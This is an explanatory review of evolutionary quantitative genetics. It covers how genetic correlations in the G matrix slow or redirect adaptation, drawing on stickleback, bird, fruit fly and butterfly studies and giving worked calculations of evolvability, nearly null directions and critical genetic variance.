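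The simplest version of Schluter's interpretation, a slow approach to one fixed peak, cannot fully explain the long duration. In the worked example, g_max has nine times as much variance as the other direction, and the population has mostly turned towards the optimum within 100 generations. The ratio was similar in the Enos Lake fish, where the other four directions averaged about a tenth of the variance of g_max. Yet stickleback populations have had thousands of generations in their lakes, and the older species in Schluter's data have had far longer. Weaker selection would lengthen the delay, but hardly to four million years.

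Schluter recognized this problem and suggested that populations may face many peaks and move between them only occasionally. If each population tends to climb the peak nearest to g_max, the bias persists for as long as the population stays there. Genetics would then determine which optimum a population reaches, and an optimality model that identified only the highest peak could be permanently wrong.

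Later work has mostly repeated the main finding. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* (Stansfield and Parsons, 2024) cites many studies in which evolution followed g_max and a few in which it did not. One study it describes found that evolution was three to four times slower when selection and g_max were not aligned.

### Correlations in living populations

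Differences between species are the result of selection that nobody observed. In living populations, biologists can estimate both G and β and calculate how much the correlations matter now. Agrawal and Stinchcombe (2009), in *How much do genetic covariances alter the rate of adaptation?*, proposed dividing the predicted gain in fitness by the gain that would follow if every covariance in G were zero. When β is constant, this ratio is

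R = βᵀGβ / βᵀG₀β

where G₀ is the matrix with its covariances removed. In the two-trait example with β = (1, −0.5), R is 0.45/1.25 = 0.36, so the correlation removes 64% of the gain. If selection favoured an increase in both traits, with β = (1, 0.5), R would be 2.05/1.25 = 1.64, and the correlation would speed up adaptation.

Agrawal and Stinchcombe applied the ratio to published estimates and found no overall tendency for covariances to slow adaptation. Covariances slowed it strongly in some populations, accelerated it in others, and made little difference in many. The researchers treated this result as uncertain because the quality of the data varied so much.

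Teplitsky, Tarka and colleagues (2014) sought more consistent data in *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies*. They used field studies lasting more than 12 years from ten populations of seven bird species, including red-billed gulls in New Zealand, blue tits in France and Savannah sparrows in Canada. They estimated the G matrix for wing length, tarsus length, body mass and bill length from each population's family tree, and estimated β by relating these traits to the number of chicks each bird fledged in a year.

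Genetic correlations reduced the predicted gain in fitness by an average of 28% (95% interval 15 to 40%). None of the ten estimates of R was above 1, but R was clearly below 1 in only four populations. All the traits tended to increase together genetically, so g_max corresponded to general body size and contained about 61% of the genetic variance. Selection acted nearly at right angles to g_max. Collared flycatchers, for example, raised more young if they were lighter and had longer wings. Evolvability in the direction of selection was a little over half the average for all directions.

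Part of this loss may come from errors in measuring selection. When two traits are positively correlated, a statistical model that separates their effects on fitness tends to overestimate selection on one when it underestimates selection on the other. Such errors look like selection to raise one trait and lower the other, the direction in which a positive genetic correlation most slows adaptation. The average genetic correlation in these birds was 0.35. If the phenotypic correlations were about the same, a selection gradient consisting only of error would give an R of roughly 0.78, close to the reported average of 0.72.

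The evidence is stronger for the four populations in which R was clearly below 1 (0.57 to 0.75): great reed warblers, collared flycatchers, Savannah sparrows and one population of blue tits. These are also the four in which selection on body mass was statistically clear, and it favoured lighter birds in all of them. But these values of R are predictions from one estimate of selection, and do not show that the birds evolved more slowly.

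By contrast, *Introduced populations of ragweed show as much evolutionary potential as native populations* reports that genetic covariances increased the predicted rate of adaptation in all six ragweed populations, typically by about half. In West Virginia they roughly tripled it. The genetic correlations between traits matched the combinations that selection favoured.

Results may differ this much partly because some populations have already adapted further than others. Chevin (2012) points out that Agrawal and Stinchcombe assumed constant directional selection, but β changes as a population evolves. In the two-trait example, place the optimum at 4 for trait 1 and 2 for trait 2. R begins at 1.64 because most of the distance to the optimum lies along g_max. The population soon covers that distance, and R is below 1 from the seventh generation. By the twentieth, R is 0.21, and trait 2 has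 risen to 2.6 and must fall back to 2. A population that has lived in steady conditions for a long time may therefore have already made the changes along g_max, leaving selection to act across it.

This could explain the results for birds, but it fits those for ragweed less well. Introduced populations have had less time to adapt to where they live, so R should be higher in them than in native populations, but the study found no consistent difference. In any case, R at a given moment is a poor guide to whether correlations helped or hindered a population over its history.

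### Whether selection shaped g_max

The main objection to Schluter's interpretation is that selection may favour change along g_max, or may have produced g_max. In a lake with both plankton and bottom-dwelling prey, a stickleback does well with a narrow mouth and many gill rakers, or with a wide mouth and few. Mixed combinations suit neither food. This selection favours alleles that change the traits together, and could align g_max with the difference between plankton feeders and bottom feeders. When the population later splits into two species, each specializing in one food, they will differ along g_max because the same foods shaped both g_max and the difference between the species. Schluter described this possibility and could not rule it out.

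The two explanations have opposite implications for the gambit. If genetic correlations deflected the fish's evolution, some populations may have ended up on a lower adaptive peak or may not have reached a peak yet. If selection favoured change along g_max throughout, each population may be at its optimum, and a modeller could have predicted its form from its food without knowing the genetics.

Simulations show that selection can reshape a G matrix in this way. In *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity*, the best values of two traits changed together over many generations, and the populations evolved genetic covariances that matched those changes. *Just How Much is the G-matrix Actually Constraining Adaptation?* (2009) argues that if selection can alter G quickly, past selection may matter more than the structure of G at any one time. Anole lizards provide some of the best evidence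 on how quickly G changes in nature.

The alignment may also have other causes. Schluter considered interbreeding, which brings in alleles from another species and so adds genetic variance in the direction of the difference between the two. He thought this less likely, partly because the two flycatchers interbreed but differ in a direction far from g_max. *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution* traces the alignment to development. If an organism's growth is especially sensitive to disturbance in certain directions, mutations will produce variation mostly in those directions, and species will also come to differ in those directions unless selection consistently opposes it. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* proposes that long-lasting selection on a single trait can produce the alignment if the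 other traits change as correlated responses.

Sticklebacks have also provided evidence against Schluter's view. *Foraging trait (co)variances in stickleback evolve deterministically* (Berner, Stutz and Bolnick, 2010) compared 18 lake populations with their marine ancestor. The variances and covariances of the feeding traits differed strikingly between populations, mainly because the variance of gill raker length had changed. Berner and colleagues concluded that these patterns do not predict the direction of divergence. However, they measured phenotypic variation, which may not match the genetic variation in every lake.

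Schluter proposed testing whether selection shapes g_max by comparing it between populations under contrasting selection. If g_max does not differ between them in the way expected from the difference in selection, selection probably did not shape it. In 1996 he knew of only one relevant study, on a small freshwater crustacean, *Gammarus minus*. In caves, selection favours small eyes and long antennae. The genetic correlations between eye and antenna traits were stronger in two cave populations than in two populations from springs. The correlations can therefore change, but the study did not establish whether this change was adaptive.

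Schluter estimated g_max in a lake species that is a product of the divergence he wanted to explain, so selection in the lake could have altered g_max. Estimating the G matrix in the marine ancestor would avoid this problem. If the marine fish already had the same g_max, selection for feeding in lakes could not have created it.

Biologists would also need to locate the optima without inferring them from the populations' present forms. They could release fish with many combinations of mouth width and gill rakers in both habitats and measure how fast each grows. If the best combinations lie along g_max, selection alone could account for the divergence. If they lie at a large angle to g_max, and young populations differ from their ancestor mainly along g_max while older ones differ more in the direction of the optimum, genetic correlations must have deflected the response.

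## Missing genetic variation in Australian fruit flies

Lande showed that a population facing one fixed fitness peak will eventually reach it, provided there is some genetic variance in every direction. Biologists find heritable variation in nearly every single trait they measure, but combinations of traits may lack it more often. The best-known evidence comes from two species of Australian fruit fly. *Drosophila serrata* females choose mates partly by the waxes on the males' bodies. *Drosophila birchii* is a rainforest species that dies within hours in dry air.

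### Heritable traits in unheritable combinations

Leg length is heritable, so long-legged parents tend to have long-legged children. But the difference in length between the left and right legs has almost no additive genetic variance, so hardly anyone inherits a left leg much longer than the right. A G matrix for two such traits might look like this.

| | Left leg | Right leg |
|---|---|---|
| Left leg | 1 | 0.98 |
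| Right leg | 0.98 | 1 |

The additive genetic variance is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.98)/2 = 1.98 for the combination in which both legs lengthen together, and (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.98)/2 = 0.02 for the combination in which one lengthens and the other shortens. These are the two eigenvalues of the matrix. The response to selection for unequal legs, measured in the favoured direction, would be a fiftieth of the response to equally strong selection on one leg.

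A combination like this is a nearly null direction. If fitness falls away from the optimum as a bell curve with a variance of 10, as in the stickleback example, the population closes 0.2% of its distance to the optimum each generation and takes about 350 generations to close half of it. If the correlation were exactly 1, the smaller eigenvalue would be zero and the population would not move in that direction at all, however strong the selection. Gomulkiewicz and Houle (2009), in *Demographic and Genetic Constraints on Evolution*, call this an absolute constraint and the slow case a quantitative one. Under a quantitative constraint, the gambit's prediction eventually becomes correct if the optimum stays where it is, but under an absolute constraint it stays wrong unless mutation supplies the missing variation.

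With more than two traits, a combination of traits can have no genetic variance even though no pair is closely correlated. Suppose three traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and every pair has a genetic correlation of −0.5, as when an animal divides a fixed supply of resources among them. The genetic variance of their sum is 3 + 6 × (−0.5), which is zero. No family can inherit higher values of all three, yet a biologist comparing the traits two at a time would see only moderate correlations.

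### The waxes that females prefer

A thin layer of waxy compounds called cuticular hydrocarbons covers insects' bodies. *D. serrata* flies use them to recognize mates, and females prefer males with certain blends. *Orientation of the Genetic Variance-Covariance Matrix and the Fitness Surface* (Blows, Chenoweth and Hine, 2004) compared the direction of this preference with the G matrix for the male blend.

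To estimate G, the researchers mated each of 66 males to three females and analysed the waxes of two sons from each of the 198 families. They estimated the additive variance from the resemblance between half-brothers. To measure sexual selection, they offered each of 123 females two males and analysed both males' waxes as soon as she had mated with one. Because the amounts of the compounds were proportions of a whole, they divided each by the amount of a reference compound and took logarithms, which left eight traits.

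All eight traits were heritable, with heritabilities from 0.15 to 0.60. Relative to their averages, they also had more genetic variation than is typical of sexually selected traits in other species. But female choice acted most strongly on two compounds, favouring more 2-Me-C28 (selection gradient 0.48) and less 2-Me-C30 (−0.29). The estimated genetic correlation between the two was 1.01. (A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the excess is sampling error.) Flies probably make both compounds through the same chemical pathway, and genes that increase one tend to increase the other, so the flies had little genetic variation in the direction that female choice favoured.

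Across all eight traits, four directions contained 99% of the genetic variance. The direction of sexual selection was 74.7° away from the closest combination of those four, with a 95% interval from 50.5° to 82.4°. A random direction among eight traits would on average be 45° away from the closest combination of any given four, and only about one in 70 would be as far as 74.7°. The misalignment is unusually large if the estimate is accurate, but an angle at the lower end of the interval would not be unusual. Blows and colleagues also calculated an angle of 50.7° from published data on eight traits of male guppies, and concluded that little genetic variation remained in the direction of sexual selection there too. More than a third of random directions would be at least that far away, so the guppy result adds little support.

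Blows and colleagues predicted from Lande's equation that the compounds would change by only about 1% of a standard deviation per generation, or less. This is probably too low. They had standardized the traits, so each additive variance should equal the corresponding heritability, but the variances in their matrix are only a quarter as large. The variance among half-brother families is a quarter of the additive variance, which suggests that they did not multiply it by four. With this correction, the predicted changes average about 4% of a standard deviation per generation. The correction does not affect the angles or the relative evolvability of different directions. By the published figures, evolvability in the direction of sexual selection is about an eighth of its average over all directions. At 4% per generation, however, a trait would change by a full standard deviation in 25 generations,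 so these data describe slow evolution in that direction rather than an absolute constraint.

Blows and colleagues suggested that female choice had used up the variation. If females always prefer a more extreme blend, alleles that move males towards it spread until nearly every male has them, and the remaining variation doesn't affect female choice. Hine, Chenoweth and Blows (2004), in *Multivariate Quantitative Genetics and the Lek Paradox*, studied the same species under field conditions and also thought that sustained selection might be enough to use up the variation, perhaps because mutations that improve many traits at once are rare. On this account, past adaptation left almost no genetic variation in the preferred direction, which now hinders further adaptation.

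The evidence for a limit is stronger in a related species, *D. bunnanda*. The review *The Role of Sexual Selection in the Evolution of Chemical Signals* gives the corresponding angle for this species as about 88°, almost a right angle. For *An Evolutionary Limit to Male Mating Success*, McGuigan, Van Homrigh and Blows (2008) bred *D. bunnanda* for the blend that females prefer, but neither the blend nor the males' mating success evolved.

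### Counting the dimensions

The result in *D. bunnanda* matters because a G matrix alone can easily give a false impression of missing variation. If the estimated variances of two traits are a and b, and their estimated covariance is c, the eigenvalues are

λ = (a + b)/2 ± √[((a − b)/2)² + c²]

Suppose that both traits have a true variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so that both eigenvalues are 1. A small study might estimate the variances at 1.1 and 0.9 and the covariance at 0.3. The estimated eigenvalues would then be 1.32 and 0.68. A covariance of −0.3 would give the same eigenvalues, because the formula squares it. Errors in opposite directions therefore do not cancel, and on average a study overestimates the largest eigenvalue and underestimates the smallest. The bias is worse with more traits, because there are more covariances to estimate.

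Estimated variances can even be negative, although true variances cannot. Researchers estimate genetic variance by measuring the differences between families and subtracting what chance differences among individuals would produce, and sometimes they subtract too much. Several genetic correlations in the *D. serrata* matrix exceed 1, reaching as high as 1.33, which implies that some combination of the two compounds has an estimated variance below zero. The matrix is a fair guide to where most of the genetic variation lies, but it gives poor estimates for the combinations of compounds that vary least.

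Measuring more flies per family helps only up to a point, because precision depends mainly on the number of families. Differences among 66 families can extend in at most 65 directions, so a study of 100 traits in those families would always find some directions with no apparent genetic variance. In 2015 Mark Blows's group published an analysis of the activity of 8,750 genes in male *D. serrata*, and found that many of them varied together along one genetic direction. This is good evidence for widespread pleiotropy, but no feasible number of families could show that the thousands of remaining directions lack genetic variance.

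Researchers often estimate how many dimensions G has (its rank) by fitting a model in which all the genetic variation lies along one direction, then models with two, three and so on, until another direction no longer improves the fit by more than chance would. The estimate is better read as a minimum, because a direction with little variance may not improve the fit enough to count. Gomulkiewicz and Houle note that a low estimated rank therefore need not imply a long-term constraint. A test can show at most that an eigenvalue is probably below some positive value, not that it is exactly zero.

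Kirkpatrick proposed a different measure, the effective number of dimensions, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. It was between one and two in every data set he examined. For the two legs it is 2/1.98, or 1.01, and for the waxes of *D. serrata* it is about 1.9. It measures how unevenly the variance is spread, so it can be close to one even when every direction has some variance.

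A large enough study can find some genetic variance in directions that appeared to have none. In *The dimensionality of genetic variation for wing shape* (2005), Jason Mezey and David Houle tested for absolute constraints in the wing shape of *Drosophila melanogaster*, the common laboratory fruit fly. They found additive genetic variance in every dimension of shape they measured. Some dimensions had much less than others, but in principle selection could change the wing in any of them. Their result covers one well-studied organ and does not rule out absolute constraints on combinations of wing shape with other traits, such as survival.

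Gomulkiewicz and Houle also suggest a way to show that a direction has little genetic variance. The genetic variance of a combination of traits cannot exceed its phenotypic variance, which is much easier to estimate because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of individuals measured. If left and right legs hardly ever differ in length, the genetic variance of the difference must be small too. But if the legs do differ, the method can't show whether the genetic variance is small, because the differences could be environmental.

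### Why attractiveness stopped improving

A breeding experiment avoids most of these problems by testing directly whether a population can respond to selection. Hine, McGuigan and Blows (2011), in *Natural selection stops the evolution of male attractiveness*, selected male *D. serrata* for the blend that females prefer. The blend responded at first, and over seven generations one gene with a large effect on it rose in frequency from 12% to 35%. Neither the blend nor the gene's frequency changed further between the seventh and eleventh generations, although the researchers kept selecting.

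Genetic tests showed that the flies still had variation in the blend. The tests also ruled out heterozygote advantage, which can leave a population with no additive genetic variance in fitness, as at the sickle-cell equilibrium. Sztepanacz (2011), in *The genetic limits to trait evolution*, gives another reason to doubt that heterozygote advantage explains limits in general. Inbreeding replaces heterozygotes with homozygotes, so if heterozygote advantage held a population at its limit, every inbred line should fall below the population's average, but breeders do not generally see this.

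The remaining explanation was that selection on something else opposed the artificial selection. When Hine and colleagues stopped selecting, the population lost 52% of its gain within five generations. They concluded that, although the blend varied genetically, little or none of that variation would make males more attractive without reducing their survival or fertility. A G matrix for the waxes alone could not have revealed this, just as the correlations between pairs of traits could not reveal the fixed budget.

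One possible disadvantage is water loss. The waxes also keep insects from drying out, and according to *Transcriptional Control of Quality Differences in the Lipid-Based Cuticle Barrier*, differences in these compounds explain why *D. birchii* and *D. serrata* differ in their resistance to dry air. The gene involved codes for an enzyme that makes methyl-branched compounds, the class that includes 2-Me-C28 and 2-Me-C30. Nobody has shown that water loss was the disadvantage in the breeding experiment.

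Whether the plateau counts against the gambit depends on the source of the harm. Sztepanacz distinguishes between harmful effects of the trait itself and side effects of the alleles behind it. If the preferred blend makes a fly lose water, it harms any male that has it. The plateau is then close to the best compromise between attractiveness and survival, and a modeller who included water loss could have predicted it without knowing any genetics. If the allele that improves the blend also damages something unrelated, such as the immune system, a male who got the same blend from other alleles would avoid that damage. The population would then be stuck below its optimum until such alleles arose.

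Sztepanacz and Rundle (2012) looked for signs that such side effects are common. If most alleles that shift the blend away from its average also do harm, males with unusual genotypes should do badly, and genetic variance should be greater among unsuccessful males than among successful ones. It was greater among unsuccessful males for seven of the eight traits. If the traits were independent, at least seven would differ in the expected direction by chance about 3.5% of the time. But the traits are strongly correlated, so they amount to fewer than eight separate tests, and no single trait showed a significant difference. In a later study described by Johnston and colleagues, Reddiex and Chenoweth combined G with whole-genome data from wild-derived lines of *D. serrata* and concluded that the constraint on the waxes probably comes from many genes.

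### Drought in the rainforest

*D. birchii* once seemed to be a simpler case, in which a single important trait had almost no heritable variation. Hoffmann, Hallas and colleagues (2003), in *Low potential for climatic stress adaptation in a rainforest Drosophila species*, took flies from the most drought-resistant population they could find and put them in very dry air. They rescued the longest survivors, bred from them, and repeated this for more than 30 generations. Resistance did not increase. Comparisons of parents with offspring also showed little heritable variation in drought resistance, although the same flies had plenty in body form and in stretches of DNA used as genetic markers, so the population did not lack genetic variation in general.

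A failure to respond to selection cannot show that heritability is zero. If the selected parents were one standard deviation more resistant than average in each generation, a heritability of 0.01 would raise resistance by only 0.3 standard deviations in 30 generations. Gomulkiewicz and Houle estimate that samples of 50 flies reliably reveal differences of about 0.5 standard deviations, so this response could easily go unnoticed. Still, a population that evolves so slowly would gain little protection against a drying climate.

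Belinda van Heerwaarden and Carla Sgrò, who had worked with Hoffmann, questioned his team's test because it kept the air at about 10% relative humidity, far drier than a rainforest is likely to become. In 2014 they repeated the work at 35%, closer to what climate projections suggest for the next 30 to 50 years. According to The New York Times (2014), the flies still died after about 12 hours on average, but some families survived longer than others, and the difference was partly genetic. After only five generations of selection, one rainforest species survived 23% longer.

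The two results are compatible because survival at 10% humidity and survival at 35% are different traits. The later experiment suggested that different genes affect them, so the genetic correlation between them must be well below 1. The flies had heritable variation in survival at 35% humidity but very little at 10%. Hoffmann's result still holds for extreme dryness, but it no longer supports the claim that these species cannot adapt to drought. Any claim of an absolute constraint has the same weakness, because researchers can test only the environments they think of, and a change in conditions can expose variation that could not be measured before.

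The 23% gain, from a base of 12 hours, was less than three hours. Hoffmann welcomed the finding but told The New York Times that the original warning still held, because the flies might adapt too slowly to keep pace with the climate.

In other species, drought resistance can increase as a by-product of selection on another trait. *Cross-tolerance evolution is driven by selection on heat tolerance in Drosophila subobscura* (2025) reports on flies selected for heat tolerance. In lines selected under slowly rising temperatures, females also became more resistant to drying, and their risk of death in dry air was 58% lower than that of control females. Males' resistance to drying did not change. Such a by-product cannot overcome an absolute constraint, because a correlated response requires genetic covariance between the two traits, and a trait with no additive genetic variance cannot covary genetically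 with any other. The experiment shows that *D. subobscura* has heritable variation in drought resistance, but it is uncertain whether *D. birchii* has any in extremely dry air.

### When slow adaptation is too late

Hoffmann's objection raises the question of how much genetic variance is enough. Gomulkiewicz and Houle answer it by tracking a population's size along with its traits. Under a quantitative constraint, a population has some genetic variance but not much, so it could adapt if it had unlimited time. If it dies out before it adapts, the outcome is the same as if it had no variance.

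In their model, a population's growth depends on how far its average is from the optimum. Each individual leaves F surviving offspring, on average, when the population's average is at the optimum, and

F × exp(−d²/2ν²)

when it is a distance d away. Here ν sets how quickly growth falls with distance. From published studies of selection, Gomulkiewicz and Houle put ν² very roughly at 6.5 times the phenotypic variance. If distances are in phenotypic standard deviations and F is 2, the population shrinks whenever it is more than about three standard deviations from its optimum.

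Now suppose that the environment changes steadily, so that the optimum moves by k standard deviations in every generation. As in the earlier example of a moving peak, the population eventually trails the optimum at a constant distance,

d = kν²/V

where V is its additive genetic variance. Putting this distance into the growth formula, and requiring at least one surviving offspring per individual, gives the critical variance:

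V_crit = kν/√(2 ln F)

If the optimum moves by 0.05 standard deviations per generation, the critical variance is 0.108. Because the phenotypic variance is 1 on this scale, V is also the heritability.

| Heritability | Eventual distance from the optimum (standard deviations) | Surviving offspring per individual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.1 | 1.83 |
| 0.20 | 1.6 | 1.63 |
| 0.11 | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.89 |
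| 0.05 | 6.5 | 0.08 |

A population with a heritability of 0.10 can die out even though it responds to selection in every generation. Heritabilities of traits related to fitness average 0.2 to 0.3, which would be enough for survival in this case, but almost a fifth of published estimates are below 0.1. Gomulkiewicz and Houle cite simulations of *D. birchii* in which very small populations could not survive a warming climate when the heritability of heat resistance was below 0.1.

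When adaptation involves several traits, the heritability of each one can be misleading about whether a population will survive. Suppose that two traits each have a heritability of 0.3, that their genetic correlation is 0.98, and that the optimum shifts for only one of them. In the long run the population has to change that trait without changing the other, so the relevant variance is the conditional evolvability, 0.3 × (1 − 0.98²), or about 0.012. If selection on each trait is as strong as before, this is roughly a ninth of the critical value, and the population would die out.

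Gomulkiewicz and Houle define the nearly null space of G as the directions in which genetic variance is too low for the population to survive the change it faces. Researchers can therefore test an eigenvalue against a positive threshold, whereas they could never show that it is exactly zero. Under this definition, the same direction can be nearly null for a population in a rapidly changing climate but not for one in a slowly changing climate.

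The model applies best to populations well below the number their habitat can support, such as colonists or survivors of a sudden change. In a crowded population, deaths from poor adaptation may only make room for others that would otherwise have died, so numbers need not fall. The model also leaves out chance and any loss of genetic variance as numbers decline. Gomulkiewicz and Houle expect both to make the danger greater than they calculated.

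## Selection against genetic correlations in butterfly eyespots and fly wings

The selection experiments on *D. serrata* and *D. bunnanda* tested for missing variation by breeding for a particular blend of waxes. Breeders can test a genetic correlation in a similar way. The breeder starts several lines from one population in which two traits have a positive genetic correlation. In some lines, the breeder selects parents in each generation with high values of both traits, or low values of both. In others, the breeder selects against the correlation, choosing parents with a high value of one trait and a low value of the other. Unselected control lines show changes caused by chance or rearing conditions, and replicate lines show whether a result is repeatable.

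If the opposed lines do not change, the population may lack the necessary variation, as in a nearly null direction. If they change but then stall, or slip back once selection stops, as the *D. serrata* lines did, using the variation may reduce fitness.

### Eyespots of different sizes

The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has rows of eyespots on its wings, each with a white centre, a black disc and a gold outer ring. Monteiro, Brakefield and French (1994), in *The Evolutionary Genetics and Developmental Basis of Wing Pattern Variation*, selected for larger and smaller sizes of a single eyespot. Selecting on one eyespot also changes the others, because the same genes affect them.

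In a 2002 paper, Patrícia Beldade, Koops and Brakefield tried to change the sizes of the two eyespots on the upper side of the forewing independently, although the sizes have a genetic correlation of 0.58. They measured 2,254 females and bred two lines in each of four directions: both eyespots large, both small, and each one large with the other small. They also kept three control lines. In each of ten generations, they measured about 170 females per line and chose 35 to 40 of them to mate with unselected males.

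The lines selected along the correlation ended 4 to 6 standard deviations from the controls. The lines selected against it produced pairs of large and small eyespots that did not exist in the starting population. Relative to the amount of selection, eyespots changed almost as fast against the correlation (0.31 on average) as along it (0.33). Breeders have also separated eyespot size from development time in 11 generations in this species.

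Beldade and colleagues concluded that natural selection, rather than internal constraints, mainly shaped the diversity of these wing patterns. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* (2021) objects that eyespots can change only through changes in development, so development is part of the reason the lines responded as they did.

The similar rates also make the correlation look like less of an obstacle than it would be in nature. A breeder who always keeps the most extreme fifth of the females selects equally hard in every direction, measured in standard deviations, even where the butterflies vary little, but the strength of natural selection isn't scaled to the variation in this way. If each eyespot's size has a variance of 1, the phenotypic correlation of 0.52 gives a variance of 1.52 along the correlation and 0.48 against it. For a given selection gradient, the response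 is proportional to the rate multiplied by this variance, which is 0.33 × 1.52 = 0.50 along the correlation and 0.31 × 0.48 = 0.15 against it. Under equally steep natural selection, the opposed combinations would therefore still evolve, but only about 30% as fast.

### Eyespots of different colours

In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) applied the same design to colour composition, which is how much of an eyespot is black and how much is gold. They used the fourth and sixth eyespots on the underside of the hindwing, whose colour compositions have a genetic correlation of 0.68. Starting from 1,056 females, they bred two lines for each direction of selection and two control lines. In each of ten generations, they measured about 209 females per line and kept 40 as mothers.

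Selection for two blacker or two golder eyespots moved the lines 2 to 3 standard deviations away from the controls. Selection for one black and one gold eyespot produced no new combinations. The four lines selected this way responded, on average, about a sixth as fast as the lines in which both eyespots were selected in the same direction, and in three of the four, one of the two eyespots did not change significantly.

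Allen and colleagues attribute the contrast to how eyespots develop. In the pupa, cells at the centre of each future eyespot release a signal that weakens as it spreads. Surrounding cells turn black where the signal is strong, gold where it is weaker, and the wing's usual brown where it is weakest. Suppose the signal starts at 16 units and halves every 0.2 mm, and that cells turn black above 4 units and gold between 1 and 4. The black disc then has a radius of 0.4 mm and the whole eyespot a radius of 0.8 mm. If one centre releases twice as much signal, its eyespot's radius grows to 1 mm and the other eyespots don't change. But if the threshold for black rises to 8 units across the wing, the black disc's radius shrinks to 0.2 mm in every eyespot whose signal starts at 16 units.

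On this account, each eyespot has its own signal, so genes can change one eyespot's size alone, but the thresholds are shared across the whole wing. To test this, the researchers pierced the forewings of pupae where there is normally no eyespot. The damage induced an eyespot, which had more gold in the gold-selected lines than in the black-selected lines. Selection on the hindwing had therefore changed the thresholds in this part of the forewing too.

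The two experiments used different wings, but that probably doesn't explain their different results. Beldade's selection on the forewing also separated the sizes of the fourth and sixth hindwing eyespots by about 2 standard deviations, so eyespots in that part of the hindwing can evolve separately in size.

Allen and colleagues emphasize that the two traits had similar genetic correlations and yet responded very differently. The estimates are too imprecise to support this firmly. If both eyespots have the same heritability, the rate of response against the correlation, as a fraction of the rate along it, should be

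(1 − r_A)(1 + r_P) / [(1 + r_A)(1 − r_P)]

where r_A is the genetic correlation and r_P the phenotypic one. For size this gives 0.84, not far from the observed 0.96. For colour, where r_P is 0.42, it gives 0.47, far above the observed 0.17. But a genetic correlation of 0.87 would give 0.17, and that is only about 1.3 standard errors above the estimate of 0.68. The colours of the two eyespots may simply be more tightly correlated than the estimate suggests.

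This would be consistent with the developmental explanation. If the thresholds apply to the whole wing, most differences in colour between a butterfly's eyespots should come from accidents of development, which offspring do not inherit, and the true genetic correlation should be close to 1. Allen and colleagues suggest this, but they allow for other explanations, such as that the starting population happened to contain rare alleles that change the eyespots' sizes independently but none that do the same for their colours.

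### A genus that escaped

If wing-wide thresholds have limited evolution for a long time, related species should differ in the relative sizes of their eyespots but not in the relative colours. Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues (2020), in *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots*, measured the two main forewing eyespots in 1,249 males from 288 species and subspecies in the group that includes *Bicyclus*. Relative size varied freely, but colour composition was tightly correlated between the two eyespots in every genus except the Madagascan *Heteropsis*, in which most species have a much broader yellow ring on the rear eyespot than on the front one.

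To find out how *Heteropsis* differs, the researchers moved the signalling cells of the rear eyespot further forward in pupae of *H. iboina*. In 473 grafted pupae, the transplanted cells produced a narrow yellow ring in the front part of the wing and a broad one wherever the signal crossed a particular vein. The signal was the same in both places, so the two regions must respond to it differently. An ancestor of these species had evolved separate thresholds, which *B. anynana* appears to lack.

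The obstacle in *B. anynana* is therefore not permanent, although lineages seem to have escaped it only rarely. The comparison does not establish that missing variation held the other genera back, because selection could also have kept their eyespot colours matched. *Heteropsis* butterflies flash their eyespots to startle predators, while the other genera mainly use theirs to draw attacks away from the body, and matching colours could be better for that purpose. Brattström and colleagues propose breeding experiments on the few *Heteropsis* species that still have matching eyespots to help distinguish these explanations.

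### Forewings and hindwings

A genetic correlation near 1 between forewing and hindwing area did not stop *B. anynana* from responding to selection on their relative size. Frankino, Zwaan and colleagues (2007), in *Internal and External Constraints in the Evolution of Morphological Allometries*, estimated the correlation at 1.0, which would leave no genetic variation in the proportions of the two wings. They then selected females with large forewings relative to their hindwings in two lines, and females with small ones in two others. After 12 generations, each pair of lines had moved about 2 standard deviations from the controls.

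The true correlation must therefore have been below 1. The heritability was about 0.27 for the area of each wing and about 0.28 for the proportions. With a phenotypic correlation of 0.95, these values imply a genetic correlation of about 0.95, which the experiment could hardly distinguish from 1. The change was small in absolute terms because the proportions vary so little. Hindwings were 2% larger than forewings in the control line, 8 to 10% larger in the lines selected for large hindwings, and 3 to 8% smaller in the lines selected for large forewings.

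Both lines selected for large hindwings stopped responding after about six generations. The researchers tested whether the variation had run out by founding new lines from them and selecting on each wing separately. Forewings became smaller but hindwings did not become larger, which suggests that variation remained for smaller forewings but not for larger hindwings.

They then tested how the new proportions affected mating success. They crossed the replicate lines and, from the same crosses, chose 30 males with large forewings, 30 with large hindwings and 30 with ordinary proportions. They dusted each group's genitals with a different colour of powder, which rubs off on females during mating, and released the males with 120 females in a planted tropical greenhouse. In both trials, the ordinary males had three times the mating success of either altered group. The butterflies had the genetic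 variation to evolve different wing proportions, but in these conditions selection strongly favoured the existing ones.

### The scaling of fly wings

In fruit flies and their relatives, the length of a wing vein called L2 increases slightly faster than wing size, a relationship that has hardly changed in at least 50 million years. Geir Bolstad and colleagues tested this relationship in 2015. It is a straight line on logarithmic scales, and its slope was 1.09 in the *Drosophila melanogaster* females they started with, so a wing 10% larger had a vein about 10.9% longer.

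Selecting on a slope is difficult because each fly grows to only one size, so its individual slope can't be measured. Frankino, Bakota and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Cryptic Scaling Relationships and the Evolution of Animal Form*, describe models in which each genotype has its own scaling relationship, and food and surroundings determine where on that line the animal falls. Bolstad's team relied on a similar idea. To make the slope steeper, they selected large flies with long veins for their size and small flies with short veins for their size. They mated large flies with small ones to limit the chance that the slope would change only because alleles for large wings and alleles for long veins had come together in the same flies.

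They selected two lines for a steeper slope and two for a shallower one, kept two as controls, and measured 100 flies of each sex per selected line in every generation. After 26 generations, the selected lines' slopes had reached the edge of the range found among 111 species.

| | Start | Selected for steeper | Selected for shallower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males | 1.08 | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| Females | 1.09 | 1.42 | 0.78 |

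The slopes changed erratically between generations. The steeper and shallower lines clearly differed from each other, but neither differed significantly from the controls, whose slopes also varied erratically. The researchers starved half the larvae in another set of lines to produce a wider range of sizes, but those lines did not respond in 19 generations. When they starved larvae from the lines that had responded, the difference between steep and shallow lines disappeared. The useful variation seems to take effect only late in larval growth, a stage that starved larvae miss. As with drought resistance in *D. birchii*, a population can seem to have variation in one environment and lack it in another.

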